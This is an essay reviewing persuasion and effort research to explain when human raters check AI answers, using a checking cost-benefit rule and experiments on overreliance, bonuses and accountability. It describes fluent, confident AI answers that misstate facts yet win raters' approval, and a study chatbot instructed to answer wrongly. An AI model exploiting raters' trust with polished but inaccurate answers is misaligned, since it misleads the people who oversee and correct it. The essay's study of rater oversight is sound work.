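Participants whose task was unimportant based their opinions on the source, whatever the description contained. Those whose task was important responded to arguments that were clearly strong or clearly weak. When these arguments contradicted the source, only the arguments affected their opinions (attenuation). When the arguments agreed with the source, both had an effect (additivity).

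When the description was ambiguous, the source also influenced motivated readers, both directly and by shaping how they interpreted the description. Their thoughts about the machine were more favourable if they believed the description came from *Consumer Reports*.

If raters react in the same way, even a motivated rater can be swayed by an answer's citation and tone when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the court had written that the landlord must bear "such repair costs as the trial judge may find due". A conscientious rater could find the ruling, read all 20 pages, and still be unsure which answer describes it better. Answer A's citation and confident tone might then lead the rater to choose it, and the rater might feel sure of the result after making a real check. This is an inference from a study of consumers, and researchers would need to test it with raters and documents.

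Letting the source settle an unclear case is sometimes reasonable. *Consumer Reports*, for example, is a better guide to answering machines than a shop's pamphlet. But raters risk being misled when they rely on cues that are weakly related to accuracy, such as fluent style, because a chatbot can write fluently whether its answer is true or false.

Motivation can make people choosier about cues. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 study by Peter Darke and colleagues, who told students that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a comprehensive exam, but gave them no arguments. They told some students that the figure came from a poll of ten people and others that it came from a poll of 1,000. Students who would have to take the exam gave the larger poll more weight, while those it would not affect followed both polls equally. The motivated students still used the cue, and their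 own thoughts about the exam leaned towards the majority view.

Clear evidence seems to limit the bias. In an experiment reported in *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and colleagues, 2005), 100 psychology students in Basel read a proposal to change their degree requirements. The arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak, and the students were told that the author was either an advanced psychology student or a less advanced chemistry student. The author's background had no detectable effect on what readers thought of the arguments or the proposal.

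The arguments, on the other hand, changed how expert the author seemed. When Reimer and colleagues took this into account, the estimated effect of argument quality on readers' opinions fell from 0.54 to 0.38 on a standardised scale. The researchers suggest that some readers judged from the arguments that the author was an expert, then applied the rule that experts are usually right. The figures fit this account, but we can't rule out that readers liked the proposal first and credited its author with expertise afterwards.

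Reimer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 1981 exam study. Students there rated how qualified the source was, regardless of what it had argued, yet the quality of the arguments affected these ratings much more than the description of the source did (F = 39.20 against 4.86). In the tenancy case, if Answer A explains the legal background well, a rater may likewise conclude that whatever produced it knows the subject, and so trust the detail about repair costs too.

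### Defending a view and getting along

Chaiken originally assumed that people want their opinions to be correct. In 1989 she and her colleagues added two other motives. Defence motivation is the desire to protect a view that one already holds or that suits one's interests or sense of self. Impression motivation is the desire to express opinions that other people will accept. Either motive can lead to quick or effortful processing, but tends to make that processing selective. People are usually unaware of this and believe they are being open-minded.

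In a 1997 study by Roger Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken, students considered an opinion poll on a campus issue that affected them personally. They judged the poll more reliable and criticised it less when the result suited them. When they also had arguments to read, an unwelcome poll led them to examine the arguments, though selectively, whereas after a welcome poll they relied on their own interests. The confidence gap can also explain this, but here the students wanted confidence that their preferred view was safe.

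A rater with strong political beliefs might immediately accept claims that support those beliefs and look for faults in claims that contradict them. The rater would then catch more errors on one side than on the other, even if they carried out each check properly.

Chen, Shechter and Chaiken (1996), in *Getting at the Truth or Getting Along*, studied impression motivation. In their second experiment, participants expected to discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should be allowed to report election results while people were still voting. Some believed their partner was in favour, and others believed their partner was against. They first read fictional scenarios designed to make them think about either finding the right answer or getting along with others. They then read a balanced essay on the issue, listed their thoughts and gave their opinion.

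Participants in the "getting along" group expressed opinions much closer to their partner's. They listed as many relevant thoughts about the issue as the other group did, so they had not been lazy. But if the partner favoured early reporting, they thought more highly of the arguments for it and less highly of the arguments against it. The group that wanted the right answer judged the arguments fairly even-handedly, whatever the partner believed.

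This result matters for measuring raters' effort, because a rater who wants to please a reviewer could spend as long on each pair, and write comments as detailed, as a rater who wants to be right. If the reviewer is known to like thorough-looking answers, the first rater may put that effort into finding reasons to prefer the longer answer. But pleasing a reviewer who opens the sources takes much the same work as being right. Chen and colleagues' participants expected a friendly conversation rather than a verdict on their work, so the effect on raters could be weaker or stronger.

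The three motives also matter outside persuasion. *Motivated Reasoning in Outcome Bias Effects* (Agrawal and Maheswaran, 2005) examined the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Wanting to be accurate reduced this bias. Wanting to defend a preference increased it when the outcome suited that preference, and people who wanted to make a good impression inferred more from outcomes.

### How far the two models disagree

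In both models, careful thought needs motivation and ability, and both explain many of the same experiments. Chaiken's model is more explicit about when thinking stops. Chaiken and Ledgerwood also write that the central and peripheral routes of the elaboration likelihood model are mutually exclusive, whereas heuristic and systematic processing can happen together and influence each other.

Petty did not accept that description. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) quotes a statement that, under his model, people usually use both routes to some degree and both affect the opinion they reach. The paper credits the words to another psychologist, Diane Mackie, but the context suggests that they come from a 1994 article by Petty. The 1986 account of the model already allowed for people who weigh a couple of the Treasury Secretary's arguments and trust his reputation for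 the rest. One of its postulates also covers influences that bias people's thoughts, as *Consumer Reports* did for readers of the ambiguous description. It is therefore too strong to say that the model treats the two routes as mutually exclusive.

A narrower disagreement remains over whether cues have less effect as people weigh the arguments more. Petty expected this trade-off and offered several possible reasons: people absorbed in the arguments may no longer have the cue in mind, the arguments may outweigh it, or people may decide it is irrelevant. Chaiken and her colleagues argued that motivation can also increase the use of cues, because people who want to be right look harder for anything that might help. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 study by Richard Sorrentino and colleagues that fits this view. Among people with a strong preference for certainty, an expert source had more influence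 when the topic was personally relevant.

The two views lead to different expectations about how raters would respond if a company paid them a bonus for correct choices. If Petty's trade-off holds, a citation should sway raters less once the bonus gives them a reason to weigh the content. If Chaiken is right, the citation's influence could persist or even grow, especially where the content doesn't make the correct choice clear. Either result would be hard to attribute to one model, though, because Petty and Cacioppo also allow a citation to serve as an argument.

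Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division into two routes. In their unimodel, cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions, and the difference between "an expert wrote this" and a page of reasoning is superficial. This fits the tenancy case fairly well, because a citation to a law journal and a sensible explanation of landlords' duties are both some evidence for Answer A, and a rater could weigh both with care.

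## Checking as a decision about costs and benefits

In the unimodel, the effect of a piece of evidence depends on how relevant it seems and how much work it takes to use. Kruglanski and Thompson imagine an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, who argues for a ban on freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener reasons that freon should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer and anything that does so should be banned. Another reasons that Smith is right about freon because Smith is an expert and experts are right. In the older theories, these listeners take different routes, although both apply a general belief to a particular fact.

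Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller. A caplet may contain a bigger dose than a tablet, but only the dose matters. Similarly, a cue may be shorter or simpler than an argument, but it doesn't have to be. In the 1981 exam study, the cue was a brief description of who had written a report, while the arguments took up most of a recording. Students with little at stake may have relied on the Carnegie name because it was easy to use. If so, a long, dense account of an author's career should sway motivated readers more than indifferent ones.

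The journal that published this argument also printed 15 commentaries, including replies from Petty's and Chaiken's groups. Kruglanski and Thompson answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). Supporters of two processes can reasonably reply that Petty and Cacioppo had already allowed for complicated reasoning on the peripheral route, so a difficult cue doesn't contradict their model. In their model, the routes differ in whether someone examines the merits of the proposal, which should affect how long the resulting opinion lasts. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion* concludes that this distinction helps explain when and how attitudes change, and that the unimodel explains nothing the older model can't.

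We can predict when raters check without settling this dispute. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, describes the unimodel as continuous with the older theories in its attention to how much people process. According to all three theories, people process more when they are motivated and able. The same prediction follows from treating a check as something that takes effort and sometimes brings a benefit.

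### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a rater has to approve or reject an answer. The decision to check depends on four quantities:

- **q** is the chance, in the rater's opinion, that the answer is wrong. We assume it is below one half.
- **d** is the chance that a check exposes the error if there is one.
- **s** is how much more a right verdict is worth to the rater than a wrong one, counting pay, job security and anything else the rater values.
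- **c** is the cost of checking.

Suppose also that the rater approves any answer they don't check, and that a check never makes a correct answer look wrong. Without a check, the verdict is right with probability 1 − q. A check adds the cases in which the answer is wrong and the rater finds out, which have probability q × d. The check is therefore worth s × q × d to the rater, and it pays when

$$s \times q \times d > c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{s \times d}$$

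When a rater compares two answers, q is the chance that the one they are leaning towards is not the better one.

Motivation (s) and ability (d) multiply, so if either is zero, even a check that takes very little effort isn't worth making. s is zero if a rater doesn't care which verdict is right, and d is zero if they can't get hold of the court ruling. The dual-process theories predict the same, but here it follows from effort alone. Cues such as a citation or a confident tone can lower q, so the same cue can both lead the rater not to check an answer and decide the verdict on it.

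If, hypothetically, a right verdict is worth $10 more than a wrong one, a check catches 80% of errors, and checking costs $1, the threshold for the chance of error is 1 / (10 × 0.8) = 0.125. A rater who is 85% sure of Answer A in the tenancy case puts the chance of error at 0.15 and so opens the ruling, while a rater who is 90% sure doesn't. In the heuristic-systematic model, these numbers imply a sufficiency threshold of 87.5%.

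If the first rater struggled with legal language and would notice the error only 10% of the time, the check would be worth 15 cents. It would pay only if a right verdict were worth about $67 more than a wrong one. An employer would probably do better sending the question to a lawyer.

A small change in the cost of checking can greatly change how many errors a rater misses. Suppose the rater correctly believes that 20% of a model's answers are wrong. A check is worth $1.60, so at a cost of $1 the rater checks every answer and misses a fifth of the wrong ones, or 4% of all answers. If the cost doubles to $2, perhaps because the sources move behind a slow login page, the rater stops checking and misses all the wrong answers. Doubling the value of a right verdict would make checking worthwhile again.

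### Better models and fewer checks

Suppose next that the rater knows how often each of several models is wrong, but can't tell which answers are the wrong ones. With the original numbers, this is what happens for every 1,000 answers:

| Wrong answers | Does the rater check? | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Yes | 320 | 80 |
| 200 | Yes | 160 | 40 |
| 130 | Yes | 104 | 26 |
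| 120 | No | 0 | 120 |
| 100 | No | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | No | 0 | 50 |

The rater misses errors in 8% of all answers when the model is wrong 40% of the time and in 10% when it is wrong 10% of the time, so the much better model leaves more undetected errors. At a 10% error rate, a check costs a dollar and is worth 80 cents, so the rater isn't being lazy or foolish by skipping it.

Whether this is bad for the company depends on what it does with the ratings. The rater approves 680 of the worse model's answers, of which 80 (about 12%) are wrong, and all 1,000 of the better model's answers, of which 10% are wrong. The approved answers are therefore slightly more accurate with the better model, but a rater who approves everything gives the company no information about which answers are right.

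The jump in missed errors also depends on checks being all or nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar decision by workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Its formula for the benefit of checking also multiplies the chance of an error by the chance of detecting it and the value of correcting it, then subtracts the cost. But the workers choose how much effort x to put into a check, and each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. In one version, the share of errors detected is 1 − e<sup>−αx</sup>, where α measures how good the worker is at checking.

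We can apply this formula to a rater who pays k for each unit of effort. The rater should continue until another unit is worth no more than it costs, which happens when

$$q\,e^{-\alpha x} = \frac{k}{s \times \alpha}$$

The left side is the share of all answers that are wrong and go undetected. The right side doesn't contain q, so as long as the rater still does some checking, a better model leaves exactly as many undetected errors as a worse one, and the rater checks less. Once the model is good enough that the rater stops checking altogether, further improvements do reduce undetected errors.

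Real checks probably lie between these cases. In the tenancy dispute, the decisive passage is near the end of the ruling, so reading a quarter of it would probably achieve nothing. But if an answer contains ten separate facts, a rater can usefully look up just the three most doubtful ones.

Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in checking ability can lead one worker to check and another to accept whatever the AI produces. Some workers' results can get worse as the AI improves, even if they have no biases, because they put in the effort of checking while the institution bears much of the loss from errors. A less accurate model can also be the better purchase. In a numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), buyers choose between a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time and a more expensive one that is wrong 13% of the time. Because users of the cheap model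 compensate by checking more, it gives higher total welfare unless more than about a quarter of users have a lot to lose.

### Satisficing in surveys

Krosnick's 1991 account of survey respondents has a similar structure. To answer a question well, respondents have to work out what it means, search their memories, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. Krosnick argued that they are more likely to skimp on these steps when the task is difficult, and less likely when they are able and motivated. Survey researchers sometimes write this as difficulty divided by the product of ability and motivation, which closely resembles c / (s × d).

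He also distinguished degrees of satisficing. A mild satisficer goes through every step carelessly and may settle for the first acceptable option. A more extreme one skips the memory search and the judgment, and gives a reply that looks defensible, such as "don't know" or the same score for every item. A rater who scores ten answers in a row as four out of five may also be skipping these steps.

The accounts differ in two ways that matter for rating. First, Krosnick's has no equivalent of q, since people reporting their own opinions don't usually begin by asking how likely a proposed answer is to be wrong, so it doesn't predict that better AI leads to less effort. Second, a survey respondent who makes a full effort searches their own memory, where their opinions are, so a rater could do everything Krosnick asks of a good respondent and still not look up the ruling.

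### Evidence that thinking is a cost

The cost of a check, c, includes mental effort as well as time. Psychologists had long assumed that people avoid such effort, as in Taylor's phrase "cognitive misers", but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, found no direct experimental test of this assumption. In their first experiment, 43 people repeatedly chose a card from one of two decks on a screen. If the number on the card was blue, they said whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour usually stayed the same from card to card in one deck but usually changed in the other, so people using the second deck had to keep switching tasks.

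Participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. They weren't trying to finish early, because the researchers had told them the session would last an hour whatever they did. Avoiding mistakes didn't explain the result either. The 14 people who made more errors with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they had never noticed a difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

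Later experiments have found the same preference. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (r = 0.21), so hiring clever raters won't necessarily lead to more checking. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, participants chose the easier one on 87% of trials.

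The preference for less effort isn't universal. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports that people were fairly indifferent when two options were close in difficulty, and that some preferred the harder one. Kool's experiment offered no reward for the extra work of the harder deck, whereas checking an answer does have a reward. These results therefore support counting effort as a cost, but don't show how large a reward would overcome it.

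### Recruiters with better and worse assistants

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of whether good AI makes people careless. His mathematical model resembles the checking rule but simplifies it by assuming that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. People in the model make an effort only when the AI leaves them unsure. They make mistakes only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect, because they always do the work themselves with a useless AI and don't need to with a perfect one.

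Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was, let them practise with feedback, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The estimates below come from the last 32 applications:

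| AI assistance | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent over a third less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, as the rule would predict. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI slowed people down, perhaps as they worked out which of its recommendations to trust. Recruiters could click on an application to see more of the candidate's details, and the number of clicks barely differed between the two AI groups (p = 0.29). The slower group therefore seems to have spent longer thinking about much the same information (elaboration) rather than looking up more of it (checking).

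Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer, though still borderline, on a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence (p = 0.06).

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes a claim from a popular book by Ethan Mollick that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none. Dell'Acqua's results don't show this. His estimate for recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate is about two points better than for those without AI, and the two are not clearly different. Collins also asks whether people might do better without checking the AI's answers. In this experiment they would have, because a recruiter who always followed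 the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a newer experiment that measured actual checks. Online participants judged whether statements were true and had a link to Google. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. Without this estimate, participants reported using outside sources for 69% of statements and clicked the Google link for 42%. With it, the figures fell to 63% and 37%, and time per statement fell from 48 to 45 seconds.

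People also made less effort when the AI was more confident, which fits the rule if confidence lowers q. But the reductions were modest, and accuracy rose from 69% to 72% because what participants learned from the AI improved accuracy more than skipping checks reduced it. Raters may gain less, since they usually receive only the answers they must judge, without a separate, well-calibrated estimate of whether each is correct.

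### Mazes, highlighted paths and a 50-cent bonus

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied the effort and rewards of checking. Earlier studies had found that people often accept an AI's wrong suggestions even when it explains them. The researchers suspected that reading the explanations was often about as much work as doing the task, so the explanations did little to make checking easier.

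Across five experiments, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. In the main experiments, a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

Participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where finding the way out was easy. Highlighting the route made them accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped much less than highlighting because people had to trace them onto the maze. In a small exploratory test that showed the part of the route beyond the wall in blue, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

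In another experiment, which used the largest mazes, 114 participants earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. If a check always finds the error and 20% of suggestions are wrong, then under the rule a check is worth 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. The other experiments paid participants $4 for 20 minutes. At that rate, 10 cents is the pay for 30 seconds of work, and 0.2 cents is the pay for less than one second.

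Making checking easier seems to have worked better than raising the reward. In the same experiment, the estimated effect of highlighting the route was 2.47 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.93 for the larger bonus. The size of this gap depends on the particular bonus and maze, so it doesn't show that employers should always spend money on tools instead of pay.

The last experiment measured effort in money by testing how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice. In medium mazes, people valued a highlighted route about 19 credits (roughly two cents) more than written directions.

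Tracing a route through a maze is a real check because it tests the AI's suggestion against the maze. But participants had everything they needed on the screen and required no special knowledge. Checking a legal answer can mean finding a document, understanding it and deciding whether it is the right one, and a highlight would help only if it pointed to the relevant passage. The experiments show that people respond to effort and rewards in the direction the rule predicts, but they don't show how much raters would respond.

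### What the rule leaves out

In the maze experiments without bonuses, a correct answer earned nothing extra, so s would have been zero if only money counted. Participants still used the highlighted routes. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have taken pride in getting them right. We could include enjoyment and pride in s, but then we could explain any amount of checking after the fact by supposing that the rater cared enough. To test the rule, researchers have to measure or vary costs and rewards separately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

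The rule also assumes that raters decide afresh whether to check each answer. But a rater who has approved hundreds of good answers may keep approving answers out of habit after the company switches to a worse model. Another rater may open every citation because a trainer once told them to, even when errors are rare.

Checks can also introduce errors, as when a rater misreads the ruling and rejects a correct answer. Suppose this happens with 5% of correct answers. For the rater who is 85% sure, checking then adds 12 percentage points of accuracy by catching errors but loses about four by rejecting correct answers. The check is worth 78 cents instead of $1.20, which is less than its $1 cost. These false alarms matter more as models improve, because there are more correct answers to reject and fewer errors to catch.

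Raters can also misjudge their own ability. A rater who overestimates d may spend an hour on a ruling they don't understand, and one who underestimates it may never open a ruling they could have read in ten minutes. Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers underused the AI's estimates, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also overruled an AI that they had been told was right more than 99% of the time. They made the correct decision in 85% of cases when they could have done so in all of them.

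People may also have little idea which answers are wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no information about the AI's uncertainty checked its wrong answers no more often than its right ones. When participants saw how uncertain the AI was about the answer as a whole, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Displaying uncertainty word by word produced no such difference.

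Raters would miss far fewer errors if they could tell which questions a model is likely to get wrong. Suppose it gets 10% of answers wrong overall, but 42% on a difficult fifth of questions and only 2% on the rest. With the original numbers, a rater who can't tell which questions are difficult never checks and misses all 100 errors in every 1,000 answers, while a rater who can tell checks only the answers to the difficult questions and misses about 33.

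Misjudging q, the probability that an answer is wrong, can do more damage than having to put a lot of effort into each check. If polished writing convinces a rater that a model is wrong 10% of the time when it is wrong 40% of the time, the rater won't check any of its answers and will approve 400 wrong ones in every 1,000. A rater with the same pay, skill and tools who knew the true error rate would approve 80 wrong ones.

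## Motivation: what pay, stakes and accountability change

Under the checking rule, raters check more when a right verdict is worth more to them. Employers can make it worth more through bonuses, the threat of losing work, or a supervisor who asks questions. But raters who try harder aren't necessarily right more often. In some experiments on reasoning and on AI advice that measured effort and accuracy separately, only effort rose.

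### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi six kinds of problem that people often get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the student has to give the price of the ball. Many people say 10, but the answer is 5. In another, the student has to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, if 1% of women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, but most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is.

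The researchers randomly offered students a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a right answer. The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income. Students who could win it spent 39% longer on each question. On puzzles like the bat and ball, right answers rose from 38% to about 48%. The larger bonus had no detectable effect on performance on the other five kinds of problem. On the mammogram problem and a similar one about car accidents, students spent over two minutes longer when the wording used probabilities, and did no better. The estimates rule out an improvement of more than about four percentage points.

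Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a tempting first answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. In the checking rule, multiplying the value of a right verdict by 100 has little effect if the chance of finding the error is close to zero. The students also had nothing to look up, so they spent the extra time thinking rather than checking.

The smaller bonus had even less effect. Students who could win $1.30 spent about as long on each question as students had spent on unpaid questions earlier in the session. The researchers also asked 45 economists and 23 Harvard students to predict the results. These forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. An employer who shared their expectations would overestimate how much bonuses help, at least for difficult reasoning.

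### Paying people to doubt an AI

People may respond better to pay when they only have to question an answer someone else has supplied. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They call adopting its answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

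In their third experiment, 450 people took part online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot. The table shows how often each group was right, including when people chose not to consult the chatbot:

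| Situation | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot gives right answers | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right from wrong rather than just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and did much worse with a faulty chatbot than alone.

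The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because participants also got feedback. People learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes, which should raise their estimate of the chance of error (q in the checking rule), while a bonus raises the value of being right (s). Raters usually can't get feedback this quickly because nobody has yet established which answer is right, and a bonus alone would probably help them less.

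Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money on its own. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. Some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while others had no money at stake.

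In their third experiment, the money reduced the number of questions on which people asked for the AI's advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% people achieved with the same money at stake and no AI. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, which is closer to a rater's situation, and the money raised correct answers from 7% to 14%.

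Money also made people a little more willing to admit that they didn't know. In the third experiment, people with access to the AI declined to answer 8% of the time when they could lose money and 2% when they couldn't. Without the AI, the figures were 41% and 32%. In an earlier experiment in the series, access to the AI nearly doubled people's confidence, even with money at stake. This suggests that bonuses have limited effects partly because people who feel sure of a fluent answer think an error is unlikely, even though it would cost them more.

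Hurrying people had a different effect from paying them. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about three quarters of the time with or without the limit. Giving raters more time might therefore improve their own reasoning without making them question the AI's answers more, though neither experiment tested raters.

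### Paying for the appearance of effort

An employer could also pay people for working independently. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues asked 180 people to identify objects in distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggested answer and its confidence level. They could accept the suggestion or identify the object themselves.

The researchers first worked out how large a bonus should be. If solving an image costs effort λ and a person succeeds with probability P, a bonus that they receive only when they succeed has to be λ/P to cover the effort on average. Someone who succeeds half the time needs a bonus worth twice the effort. The researchers then compared three ways of paying people, all with the same maximum total:

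| Payment | Suggestions accepted | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6p for any right answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any image correctly | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving an image correctly when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's suggestion, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant, though each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be impossible to tell from chance in groups of 60 people. The targeted bonus looked more useful on images that people usually judge better than the AI does, where accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% under the ordinary payment.

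Some participants collected the bonus without doing the work. With the bonus for solving any image, people chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer in 45.4% of cases, compared with 17.3% under the ordinary payment. Some of them must have looked at the image and agreed with the AI, but others said they chose to solve images where they already agreed with it, to get the bonus. If an employer paid raters for each source they opened, some would probably open the court ruling without reading it.

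### Answering to someone

Many raters know that a reviewer may question their choices. Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect or makes them worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite that review when they warn that accountability is "no panacea".

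In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to someone, respect that audience without knowing its views, and don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Tetlock's explanation assumes that people are cognitive misers. When they know what their audience thinks, they can save effort by adopting a view the audience will accept. When they don't know, they have to anticipate objections, so they examine the evidence more carefully and give more attention to anything that doesn't fit. People who learn about the audience only after making up their minds may instead put their effort into defending their decision.

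Raters usually know something about their audience's views. OpenAI's contractors, for example, work from a guide that covers style. If a rater expects a reviewer to apply the same guide, the easiest choice to defend is the answer that follows it most visibly. In the tenancy case, the rater could write a sensible paragraph about why Answer A is clearer and friendlier without learning that it misreports the ruling.

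Impression motives can also lead raters to put their effort into guessing what the client wants. *Do the Right Thing* found a similar effect among staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Employers have to tell raters their views on style, but they can avoid revealing which answer they expect to win. They can also tell raters before they start that a reviewer will ask how they established the facts. Many researchers on judgment prefer this kind of accountability, in which people have to justify how they decided. They worry that people held accountable only for results become anxious and more likely to cling to earlier decisions. None of the experiments described here tested whether having to justify their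 process would lead raters to check more.

### What low effort looks like in the data

Employers rarely see a rater's effort directly, so they look for signs of it. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) studied such signs in the work of 73 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote a total of 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about them.

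The researchers recorded time and keystrokes, and looked for possible shortcuts such as writing very short questions, copying text from the passage, reusing the same wording, and always putting the right answer first. Even after they had screened out people who wrote invalid questions, 68% of the workers they analysed were in the top quarter for at least one of six signs of shortcuts, and 14% for at least four. Some workers will always be in the top quarter for each sign, however little they use shortcuts. A more informative result is that workers who showed more of these signs also tended to do worse on puzzles like the bat and ball.

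The shortcuts affected models trained on the questions. Malaviya and colleagues trained one model on the work of the third of workers who showed the most signs of shortcuts, and it answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly. A model trained on the same amount of work from randomly chosen workers answered 86.9% correctly. Neither longer passages nor a worker's progress through the task predicted shortcuts, so the researchers found no simple sign that difficulty or fatigue had caused them.

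Writing questions is different from rating answers, but an employer could look for similar signs in ratings. A rater might spend the same few seconds on every pair of answers, however long they are, choose the first answer unusually often, or write the same comment again and again. These patterns would not prove that the rater was careless about a particular pair, and a rater who shows none of them may still have checked nothing.

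Chatbots make some of these traces less useful. Raters can hand the task to a chatbot, as the contractors who lost OpenAI work for using AI did. A chatbot can write a long and varied comment on each pair in seconds, so a detailed comment no longer shows that a rater thought about the answers. The rater may also adopt the chatbot's verdict as uncritically as Shaw and Nave's participants adopted its solutions, in which case the employer gets an AI's judgment instead of the human one it paid for.

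Inconsistent ratings are another possible sign of low effort. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where a rater had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found this in 19.9% of the pairs they compared in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and in 35.7% of those in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to another version of the same request.

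When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped. This and the other changes that followed come from PluriHarms alone. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so including them makes requests look less harmful overall, whereas purely random noise would tend to average out.

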